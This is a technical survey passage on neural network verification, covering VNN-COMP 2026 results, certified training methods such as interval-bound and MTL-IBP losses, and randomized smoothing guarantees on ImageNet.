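α,β-CROWN derives some of its cutting planes from combinations of phases that it has already ruled out. Suppose one of these is again neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, and let d be 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, as in the mixed-integer encoding. Every remaining candidate then satisfies d₃ + (1 − d₇) ≤ 1, and this inequality can tighten the bounds in other cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a further addition, which discards parts of a case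 that cannot contain a counterexample. According to the developers, it cut the running time by more than half on some problems about the stability of control systems.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen programs took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The regular track consisted of 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for. All programs ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a graphics processor. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set the time limit for each problem, and programs earned no extra points for finishing early. The limits within one benchmark were supposed to total at most six hours.

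For each benchmark, the organisers rescaled the points so that the best program received 100, and then added up the results, which makes 2,400 the highest possible score. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four leading programs and for SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that came ninth:

| Program | Score | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
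| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck, the program built with Claude Code, finished less than 3% behind the winner. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, mainly used Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Most of Vibecheck's techniques are known, including mixed-integer solving and slopes optimised as in α-CROWN, but its developers call its branch-and-bound solver "maybe new". Vibecheck received no penalties in the regular track. These results are good evidence that a coding assistant can turn published methods into a fast verifier, but weaker evidence that the code is free of errors, since false proofs are hard to detect.

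α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, and SuperSimple decided 1,551, or 46%. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without ever splitting into cases. It also ran without a graphics processor. It still found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate methods therefore matter mostly for proofs, because a simple attack already finds most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks.

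### Selected problems and short time limits

These totals depend heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the problems, 1,080, come from safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. α,β-CROWN decided all of these and SuperSimple decided 823. Without safeNLP, the share of problems decided falls to 91% for α,β-CROWN and 32% for SuperSimple.

Results also depend on whether easy cases were filtered out. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. α,β-CROWN decided 160 of the remaining 200 problems, but this 80% rate is not an estimate for all test images because the easiest proofs are missing. A benchmark on networks trained to be provable goes further by including problems on which α,β-CROWN had already failed after 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN decided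 38 of the 60 problems in that benchmark.

The scores are also a poor measure of how much is solved, because they are relative to the best program. In a benchmark of networks that recognise road signs, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points for deciding 36 of 45 problems. All 36 verdicts were counterexamples, and no program proved any property. The winner lost 17 points for one wrong verdict and another 38.5 on vision transformers, where the tenth-placed program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems and no other program proved more than 123.

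Time limits, by contrast, lower the totals. Verifiers had 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 problem and 20 for each safeNLP problem. A company certifying one network could let a verifier run for days, which would probably settle some of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left open. The competition measures what programs can do quickly on many problems, so its results are useful for comparing programs but are weak evidence of how much could be proved about any one network.

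Participants can also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. On one of the seven, which concerns the stability of a controlled drone, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 problems, and no other program decided more than nine. This may reflect better methods, but a team is also likely to propose problems of a kind it has already worked on.

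### Parameters, ReLUs and changed pixels

A network with more parameters is not necessarily harder to verify. The largest network that a verifier handled in 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark, and Vibecheck proved 16. The same year, α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems open, although those networks have fewer than 4 million parameters. The road-sign networks for which nobody proved anything have fewer than 2 million. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the proposers selected their problems in different ways.

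The difficulty of verifying VGG-16 comes from ReLUs whose phase (active or inactive) is undetermined, and their number depends on how much the inputs can vary. Most of the network's parameters add little to the difficulty. About 124 million of them are in the last three layers, which contain only 8,192 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs. The linear steps take up memory, but a verifier handles them exactly.

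The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so a single pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million ReLUs, though the effect spreads in later layers. A statement that a verifier "handles VGG-16" therefore means little unless it specifies how many pixels may change and by how much.

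The number of cases a proof must cover also depends on who chooses the pixels. In the VGG-16 benchmark, the specification fixes them in advance. If an attacker may choose any three pixels of a 28 × 28 image, the proof must cover about 80 million choices. Verifiers reduce the number of separate checks by letting larger groups of pixels vary at once. For example, a proof for 20 pixels covers all 1,140 sets of three among them.

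Das and colleagues studied whether the proofs for such related cases can share work. Once the verifier has proved that every value in a box at an inner layer leads to the correct answer, it stores the box. If a later case leads only to values inside the box, the verifier can skip the rest of the proof. This works well for some networks and not at all for others. Changes to different pixels can leave different ReLUs undetermined, and a box large enough to cover many cases may leave so many undetermined that the proof fails. The researchers' program chooses where to store boxes and when to do without them. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method of sharing proofs.

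### Two graphics processors instead of one

Networks with more parameters need more memory to verify. Standard verification programs keep all the weights and the coefficients from backward substitution on one graphics processor. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models to split the memory load between two processors.

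The first technique splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one such layer, it cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, it must use interval arithmetic for some inner layers, which loosens the bounds. The second technique splits only the stored weights. It assembles the full weights of a layer just before using them and deletes them afterwards. The bounds are identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%.

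Neither technique yet allows α,β-CROWN to prove properties of much larger image classifiers. During branch and bound, the program stores a separate slope α for each ReLU in each case of the batch, and these slopes take up far more space than the weights. In a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights saved no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a robustness proof for a CIFAR-100 network on two processors, but a single processor completed the same proof with slightly less memory. They say the next step is to split the slopes.

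### Pixel distance and real variation

Most image specifications let every pixel value change by at most ε, but real images do not vary in this way. If a camera turns slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, the values along an edge between black and white can change by 255 steps. A specification with ε = 1/255 leaves out this ordinary movement, though it covers faint noise patterns that no camera is likely to record. The developers of Marabou make a similar point in Ladner and colleagues' report, where they say that researchers have mostly studied artificial changes of bounded size, although real-world shifts are of practical interest.

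Pixel distance is easy to compute, and one can state the property without a model of cameras or weather. A counterexample at a very small ε is also informative, because a classifier should not change its answer when nobody can see a difference. A proof at the same ε is less useful to someone who wants to know how the classifier will do in rain. The objection to pixel distance therefore applies mainly to proofs, and researchers have responded by looking for better sets of allowed inputs.

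One response is to describe camera movement. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel changes when the camera moves forward or turns. The specification then lets each pixel vary between its lowest and highest values during the movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, so it would take 500 such proofs to cover one centimetre. The pixels can also vary independently within their ranges, which allows combinations that no camera position produces. A proof is still valid for the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image the camera could never take.

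A second response uses a *generative model*, a network that produces images from a few numbers. If we connect its output to a classifier's input, the two form one network, and the specification can limit those numbers instead of the pixels. The Marabou team did this with a model that slants handwritten digits. Six programs decided all 72 of the resulting problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8.

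Another benchmark uses a model that generates the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21 problems, even though the largest of these networks has 68 million parameters. Splitting the input ranges is practical again because there are only five inputs.

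These proofs cover every image that the generative model produces from the allowed numbers, but they do not show that those images resemble what a real camera would record. The model may never produce fog, or it may draw vehicles incorrectly in a way that makes them easier for the second network to handle. Generative models make the allowed changes more realistic, but they add an assumption that can only be tested by comparing the generated images with real ones.

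The specification language was a further obstacle. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, had no way to apply one network twice and could not express even some simple relations between inputs and outputs. Proposers got around this by building parts of the specification into the network. In a benchmark on electrical power grids, for example, extra layers calculate the sines and cosines needed to check physical limits. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes these restrictions and also allows nonlinear formulas and several networks in one specification. All benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions of the format, and four in the extended track, which is for benchmarks with fewer votes, used only the new one.

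The new format makes it easier to state what a network should do, but people still have to work out which changes to an image matter. So far, the format has been most useful for properties that compare several runs of a network. One of the four new benchmarks tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four programs found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties.

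## Networks trained to be provable

*Certified training* changes how a network learns so that a verifier's bounds on the finished network are tight enough to prove local robustness for many images. The resulting networks are much easier to verify, but they make more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Why ordinary training makes proofs hard

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training images. For a classifier, let zᵢ be the margin over class i, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

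L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−zᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all wrong classes. The loss is close to zero when every margin is large and positive. It depends only on the outputs for the training images themselves, so a network can reach a low loss and still have counterexamples right beside those images.

Even when no counterexample exists, ordinary training does nothing to make a proof easy. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let h₁ and h₂ be two neurons that both compute ReLU(x + 1). The outputs h₁ − 1 and 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 are both equal to x. Each neuron ranges over [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for the first output and [−3, 3] for the second. Any loss based on outputs is the same for both networks, so ordinary training does not favor the one with the tighter bounds.

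*Adversarial training* addresses the counterexamples but not the loose bounds. It runs a gradient attack on each training image and computes the loss on the altered image. Networks trained this way resist attacks well but remain hard to verify. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, compare the best results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One adversarially trained network kept 57.70% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255. The best earlier certified accuracy was 9.54%, at a radius of only 1/255 and on downscaled images.

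### A loss computed from bounds

Certified training computes worst-case bounds during training and penalises the network when they are bad. The most common method uses intervals, which are cheap to compute. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs of Wx + b have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The ReLU step is the same as before, and at the last layer this gives a lower bound z̲ᵢ for each margin, valid for every image within ε of the training image. The *interval-bound loss* is the usual loss with these lower bounds in place of the margins:

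L_bound = ln(1 + Σ e^(−z̲ᵢ)).

Cross-entropy rises when a margin falls, so L_bound is at least as high as the loss on any allowed image. An attack gives a value from below, because it returns one allowed image that may not be the worst. If L_attack is the loss on that image and L_worst is the true maximum,

L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_bound.

Suppose there are two classes and the training image has margin 2. An attack finds an image with margin 0.5, and intervals give a lower bound of −3. The ordinary loss is then 0.13, L_attack is 0.47 and L_bound is 3.05. Gradient descent on L_bound raises the lower bound, and once it is above zero, intervals alone prove the image robust.

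Because the half-widths are computed with |W|, which has no negative entries, every nonzero weight widens the interval, including weights whose effects would cancel in the real network. The loss therefore favours networks with little cancellation, such as the first of the two networks above. It also rules out some useful computations that rely on differences between neurons. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that certified networks have fewer active neurons than others.

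Early in training, intervals computed at the full radius ε are so wide that learning becomes unstable. The radius therefore starts at zero and increases gradually to ε.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Training on L_bound alone costs a lot of accuracy, because it penalises the network for outputs that no allowed image can produce. De Palma and colleagues proposed a simple compromise called MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning" and "interval bound propagation"):

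L = (1 − λ) L_attack + λ L_bound.

The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it α, but it is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) Setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training, and λ = 1 gives pure interval training. In the two-class example, the mixed loss is 0.50 for λ = 0.01 and 1.76 for λ = 0.5.

The best weight depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, De Palma and colleagues found that weights between 0.001 and 0.01 gave the best compromises for a radius of 2/255, and weights around 0.5 for 8/255. Branch and bound can make up for loose bounds after training when the radius is small, so training needs to tighten them only slightly. It helps less at the larger radius, so training has to tighten the bounds more.

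A small λ thus shifts effort from training to verification. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained published networks for the radius 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, without case splits. The network trained on intervals alone had a standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly) of 67.35%. CROWN proved robustness for 53.21% of the images, and 57.50% withstood an attack, so about 4% were undecided. The MTL-IBP network had a higher standard accuracy, 80.04%, but CROWN proved robustness for only 50.09% of the images while 68.76% withstood an attack. That left almost 19% for methods that need more computation.

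The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on L_worst. This does not affect soundness, because the proof comes from a verifier that runs after training and works the same way regardless of how the weights were obtained. SABR, a rival method, also gives up the upper bound, but it does so by computing intervals only for a small box around the image that the attack returns.

A loss can apparently train a network well even if it estimates L_worst badly. De Palma and colleagues compared training losses with L_worst, which they estimated with branch and bound on 100 images. The networks with the best balance of accuracy and robustness came from losses that were too high at 2/255 and too low at 8/255.

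### Six networks and 2,994 timeouts

The VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark on certified training uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons per layer. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues report.

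| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
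| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is correct and robust. In the first row, the network classifies 8,354 of the 10,000 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 6,604 of these robust and ran out of time on 658, and the other 1,092 have counterexamples. The true share is therefore between 66.04%, if all the undecided images have counterexamples, and 72.62%, if none do.

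When these ranges overlap, certified accuracy alone doesn't show which network is more robust. At 2/255 the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard CNN-7's, but its true share could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be the more robust of the two and merely harder to verify. The ranges overlap in the other two pairs as well.

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out, and these alone took about 35 days of computing. Kaulen concludes in the benchmark's description that verification is becoming a bottleneck, since better training has little practical value if the guarantees take too much computing to establish. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that researchers should aim for networks that need less computing to verify instead of raising time limits further. When they cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the comparison between training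 methods did not change, and verification time for the SABR networks for 2/255 fell from 1,585 hours to 227.

### The cost in accuracy

Ordinary residual networks, a standard design for image classifiers, classify about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and large models first trained on other image collections exceed 99%. On unaltered images, the certified CNN-7 for 2/255 makes about three times as many mistakes as the ordinary residual networks, and the one for 8/255 makes more than eight times as many.

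The comparison should include certified accuracy as well as standard accuracy. A gradient attack at 8/255 finds counterexamples for nearly every image that an ordinary classifier gets right, so the ordinary network would have almost no certified accuracy even with a perfect verifier. Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy, so part of the loss comes from robustness itself rather than from the need for proofs. The networks' small size also contributes, since CNN-7 is small by current standards.

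The loss of standard accuracy also depends on the task. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Kaulen and colleagues trained networks with a standard accuracy of 98.66% and a certified accuracy of 93.73% at a radius of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Digits are mostly black and white, so they stay recognisable even after large changes. The trade-off between standard and certified accuracy is much worse on photographs. Someone who expects mostly ordinary pictures would have little reason to use a classifier that gets 43% of them wrong, whatever it guarantees about the rest.

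### Why looser bounds train better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that training with intervals, the loosest of the common bounds, usually gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation should improve the training loss by penalizing the network less for impossible outputs. In one comparison, the same small convolutional network was trained on MNIST with different relaxations, each used for both training and the final proofs. Intervals reached a certified accuracy of 86.8%, CROWN reached 70.2%, and a hybrid that uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output reached 75.4%. Across four datasets, a tighter relaxation beat intervals in only one case, by less than a percentage point.

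This must come from the training, because a perfect search over all possible weights would never do worse with a tighter relaxation. Suppose one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, and take the network with the highest certified accuracy under the looser one. The tighter one proves at least as many images robust for that network, so the best certified accuracy under it is at least as high. Gradient descent is not a perfect search, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the tighter relaxations that lead it to worse networks.

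Some relaxations produce bounds that change discontinuously as the network's weights change. CROWN chooses the slope of the line that bounds the ReLU from below by a fixed rule: 0 if the interval [l, u] extends at least as far below zero as above it, and 1 otherwise. For example, a network with an input x in [−1, 1] and a trainable offset w between −1 and 1 might output ReLU(x + w) + 1. The argument of the ReLU then ranges over [w − 1, w + 1].

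- If w ≤ 0, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the output is 1, which is exact.
- If w > 0, the slope is 1, and the lower bound is (w − 1) + 1 = w.

As w passes zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. The gradient to the left of the jump is zero, so it doesn't indicate the coming drop. The bound for a real network has many such jumps. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, so they don't have these jumps.

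The second property, *sensitivity*, is how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change along a path made of straight pieces. In CROWN, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and backward substitution multiplies such fractions from layer to layer, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 18 million on the degree. Real bounds may be far simpler, but such functions can have many places where gradient descent gets stuck.

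In an experiment that directly supports the first explanation, the researchers widened the intervals before every ReLU, by a constant amount in one version and by amounts that jump as the weights change in the others. The versions with jumps were always tighter than the constant one. With a widening of up to 1, the constant version still gave a certified accuracy of 80.0% on MNIST, while the version with the most jumps gave 57.0%. With a widening of up to 1.5, the figures were 77.3% and 11.3%, and a network that answers "1" for every digit would achieve about the same as the latter.

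When Jovanović and colleagues altered existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, the changes often loosened the bounds or introduced new jumps, and no altered relaxation did better than plain intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the tight relaxation but averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which evens out the jumps. Combining relaxations can also help. In Kaulen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a well-tuned method that mixes CROWN and interval bounds reached 76.78% standard and 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 71.40% and 55.54% for intervals alone.

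### What interval-provable networks can compute

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that interval arithmetic can give tight bounds even for networks that approximate complicated functions, although it ignores all dependence between neurons. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic, applied to any box of inputs in the region, gives bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. A box can be a single point, so the network's output is also within δ of f everywhere in the region. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to many other activation functions.

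If some continuous function classifies images accurately and robustly with a clear margin, then some network does the same, and interval analysis can prove that network robust. Using interval analysis therefore does not have to reduce accuracy. However, the theorem does not show that such a network is small enough to build or that gradient descent would find it.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. This seems to contradict their result from two years earlier.

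The two theorems are compatible because the 2019 theorem constructs a network for a given function and tolerance, whereas the 2021 theorem shows that any given network fails on some specification. Another network may handle that specification but will fail on a different one. The 2021 paper also proves a stronger impossibility result for networks with a single hidden layer. That result is compatible with the 2019 theorem too, because the 2019 theorem allows more layers.

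### Whether the cost is shrinking

Results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. Each cell in this table shows standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first four rows are published results that Kaulen and colleagues collected, and the last row is the CNN-7 from VNN-COMP 2026.

| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 71.52% / 53.97% | 46.29% / 33.38% |
| Intervals with improved training, 2021 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
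| SABR, 2023 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| MTL-IBP, 2023 | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |

At 2/255, standard and certified accuracy have both risen by about 12 points since 2020. At 8/255, standard accuracy has risen by almost 11 points but certified accuracy by only about two, so a given level of certified accuracy now comes with higher standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They used 300 training runs per method and radius to search for good settings, and found that the oldest method, pure interval training, nearly matches the newer ones when tuned with the same care. It reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy at 8/255. Mao and colleagues had already reported that earlier comparisons used poorly tuned settings. They also found that certified networks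 make many of the same mistakes, which suggests a common limit.

The limit may be specific to ordinary ReLU networks. De Palma and colleagues report that SortNet, a 2022 architecture designed for robustness, reached 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. At 2/255, SortNet's figures were 67.72% and 56.94%, much worse than MTL-IBP's.

Some of the reported progress is also an artefact of how researchers choose their settings. Many, including De Palma and colleagues, tuned their settings on the test images and reported the best result on those same images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using separate images for tuning. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. The proofs for the individual test images are still valid, but the published percentages overstate how often such a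 network would be correct and provably robust on new images.

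## ImageNet classifiers with added noise: guarantees from sampling

Certified training works best on small images. On ImageNet, where classifiers usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, bounds on large networks are too loose to prove much. *Randomized smoothing* avoids such bounds. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee the method allows with Gaussian noise.

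### A classifier that takes a vote

Let f be any classifier, called the *base classifier*. Add an independent random number to every colour value of an image x, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f is most likely to return for the noisy image:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

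Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise, half the range from black to white.

The guarantee uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, whereas the earlier cases limited the change to each value separately. A change of length 1 could alter one value by 255 steps on the usual 256-level scale, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

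Suppose that f returns class A for the noisy image with probability at least p, where p is above ½. Then g returns A for every image whose distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90% of standard normal numbers lie below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is about 0.64.

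This two-class form of the theorem also works for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because the other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − p.

### Why the answer cannot change within R

An attacker who adds a change δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy images by δ. All we know about f is that it returns A on at least 90% of the original cloud. The guarantee must hold for every such f, so we consider the one whose probability of returning A falls the most when the cloud moves.

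This worst f returns another class, B, on the remaining 10% of the original cloud. A loses the most probability if those 10% are the points whose probability rises by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance. The worst f therefore returns B on the 10% of the cloud that lies farthest in the direction of δ, and A everywhere else. The boundary between them is a plane at right angles to δ.

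This reduces the problem to one dimension. The plane lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.64 away from x. If δ has length d, the centre of the cloud moves d closer to the plane, and the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

At d = 0.3, the probability of A is Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 0.75, so A is still the most likely class. The probability falls to ½ at d = 0.64, which is R. Any other f with the same p gives A at least this probability at the same distance, so the radius is valid for all of them.

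R is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because for the worst f, g's answer changes just beyond R. A real network may be robust well beyond R, but proving it would require knowing more about the network than p.

The argument does not use the architecture, size or weights of f, so it applies both to a network with a billion parameters and to a program that exposes only its outputs.

### Estimating p from samples

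For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it instead:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on the true probability, with an error probability of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, return A and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

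Step 2 needs new copies because a class picked for its high count would look too probable in the same sample.

In the best case, all 100,000 copies get the answer A. If the true probability of A were q, this would happen with probability q¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. That is less than 0.001 whenever q is below 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so the lower bound p is about 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9.

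The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of agreeing samples.

| Agreeing samples | Lower bound p | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Ten times as many samples cut the probability left for other classes to about a tenth, but this raises Φ⁻¹(p) only slightly because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. For large samples, the radius grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 agreeing samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Even a classifier that returns A for every image, and is therefore robust at any distance, gets a radius of only 1.91 from 100,000 samples.

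More samples help even less when the copies get different answers. If 90% of 100,000 copies get the answer A, the radius is about 0.63, and more samples with the same share of A would never raise it above 0.64.

### What is certain and what is only very likely

The theorem guarantees that if p really is a lower bound, no change shorter than R alters the answer of g, even if the attacker knows everything about the network. Only the estimate of p can be wrong. The 0.1% error probability comes from the noise that the certifying program draws, so it does not mean that 0.1% of attacks succeed.

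The error probability applies to each image separately. Among 10,000 certified images, an average of up to ten could have a radius that is too large. Lowering the error probability to one in ten million per image gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are correct. For σ = 0.5, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.80. The procedure is still not strictly sound, but its users can make false certificates as rare as they like.

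A more serious restriction is that the guarantee covers g, not f. The original network f, run once without added noise, may classify a nearly identical image differently. A system that relies on the guarantee must therefore use g for its predictions, which also requires sampling. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues use fewer noisy copies and abstain if the leading class is not clearly ahead. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and 65% of the answers were correct. The procedure abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

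An attacker can use a change shorter than R to lower the probability of A to just over one half. The answer of g is then still A, but the prediction procedure will often abstain because its samples show no clear winner.

### Results on ImageNet

A radius is large only if f recognises images under heavy noise, which ordinary networks do badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their network on noisy images. They certified 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%. At the time, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Training with noise is still usual, but it takes extra computing and can lower accuracy on clean images, as Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

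*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for such training by putting a *denoiser* in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. Both were off-the-shelf models, and together they certified 71.1% of the images at radius 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 82.8%.

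The researchers ran only one denoising step for each noisy copy. The usual sequence of many steps makes sharper pictures, but it adds new noise at each step and invents details that can change the image's class. Under heavy noise, even a single step can mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore used a gradient attack to find noise that makes the denoiser's errors most confusing, and trained the classifier on the results. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate denoiser and classifier with one network, which they trained first to represent more and less noisy versions of an image similarly, and then to classify noisy images directly.

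The table compares certified accuracy at four Euclidean radii.

| Work | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

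The highest figures come from only 100 images. A result of 74 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 65% to 82%, so it does not establish an improvement over 71.1%. At radius 3.0, the gap between 29% and 13.1% is too large to be due to chance.

Researchers report the result from the best noise level at each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. Anyone who deploys such a classifier has to choose one noise level in advance. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' system certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0, because the certified radius is at most 0.80 even when all 10,000 samples agree. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 13.1% at radius 3.0, but 50.0% at 0.5, and its standard accuracy falls to 60.0%.

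### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify one ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the validation set would take about 64 days, which explains the small test samples.

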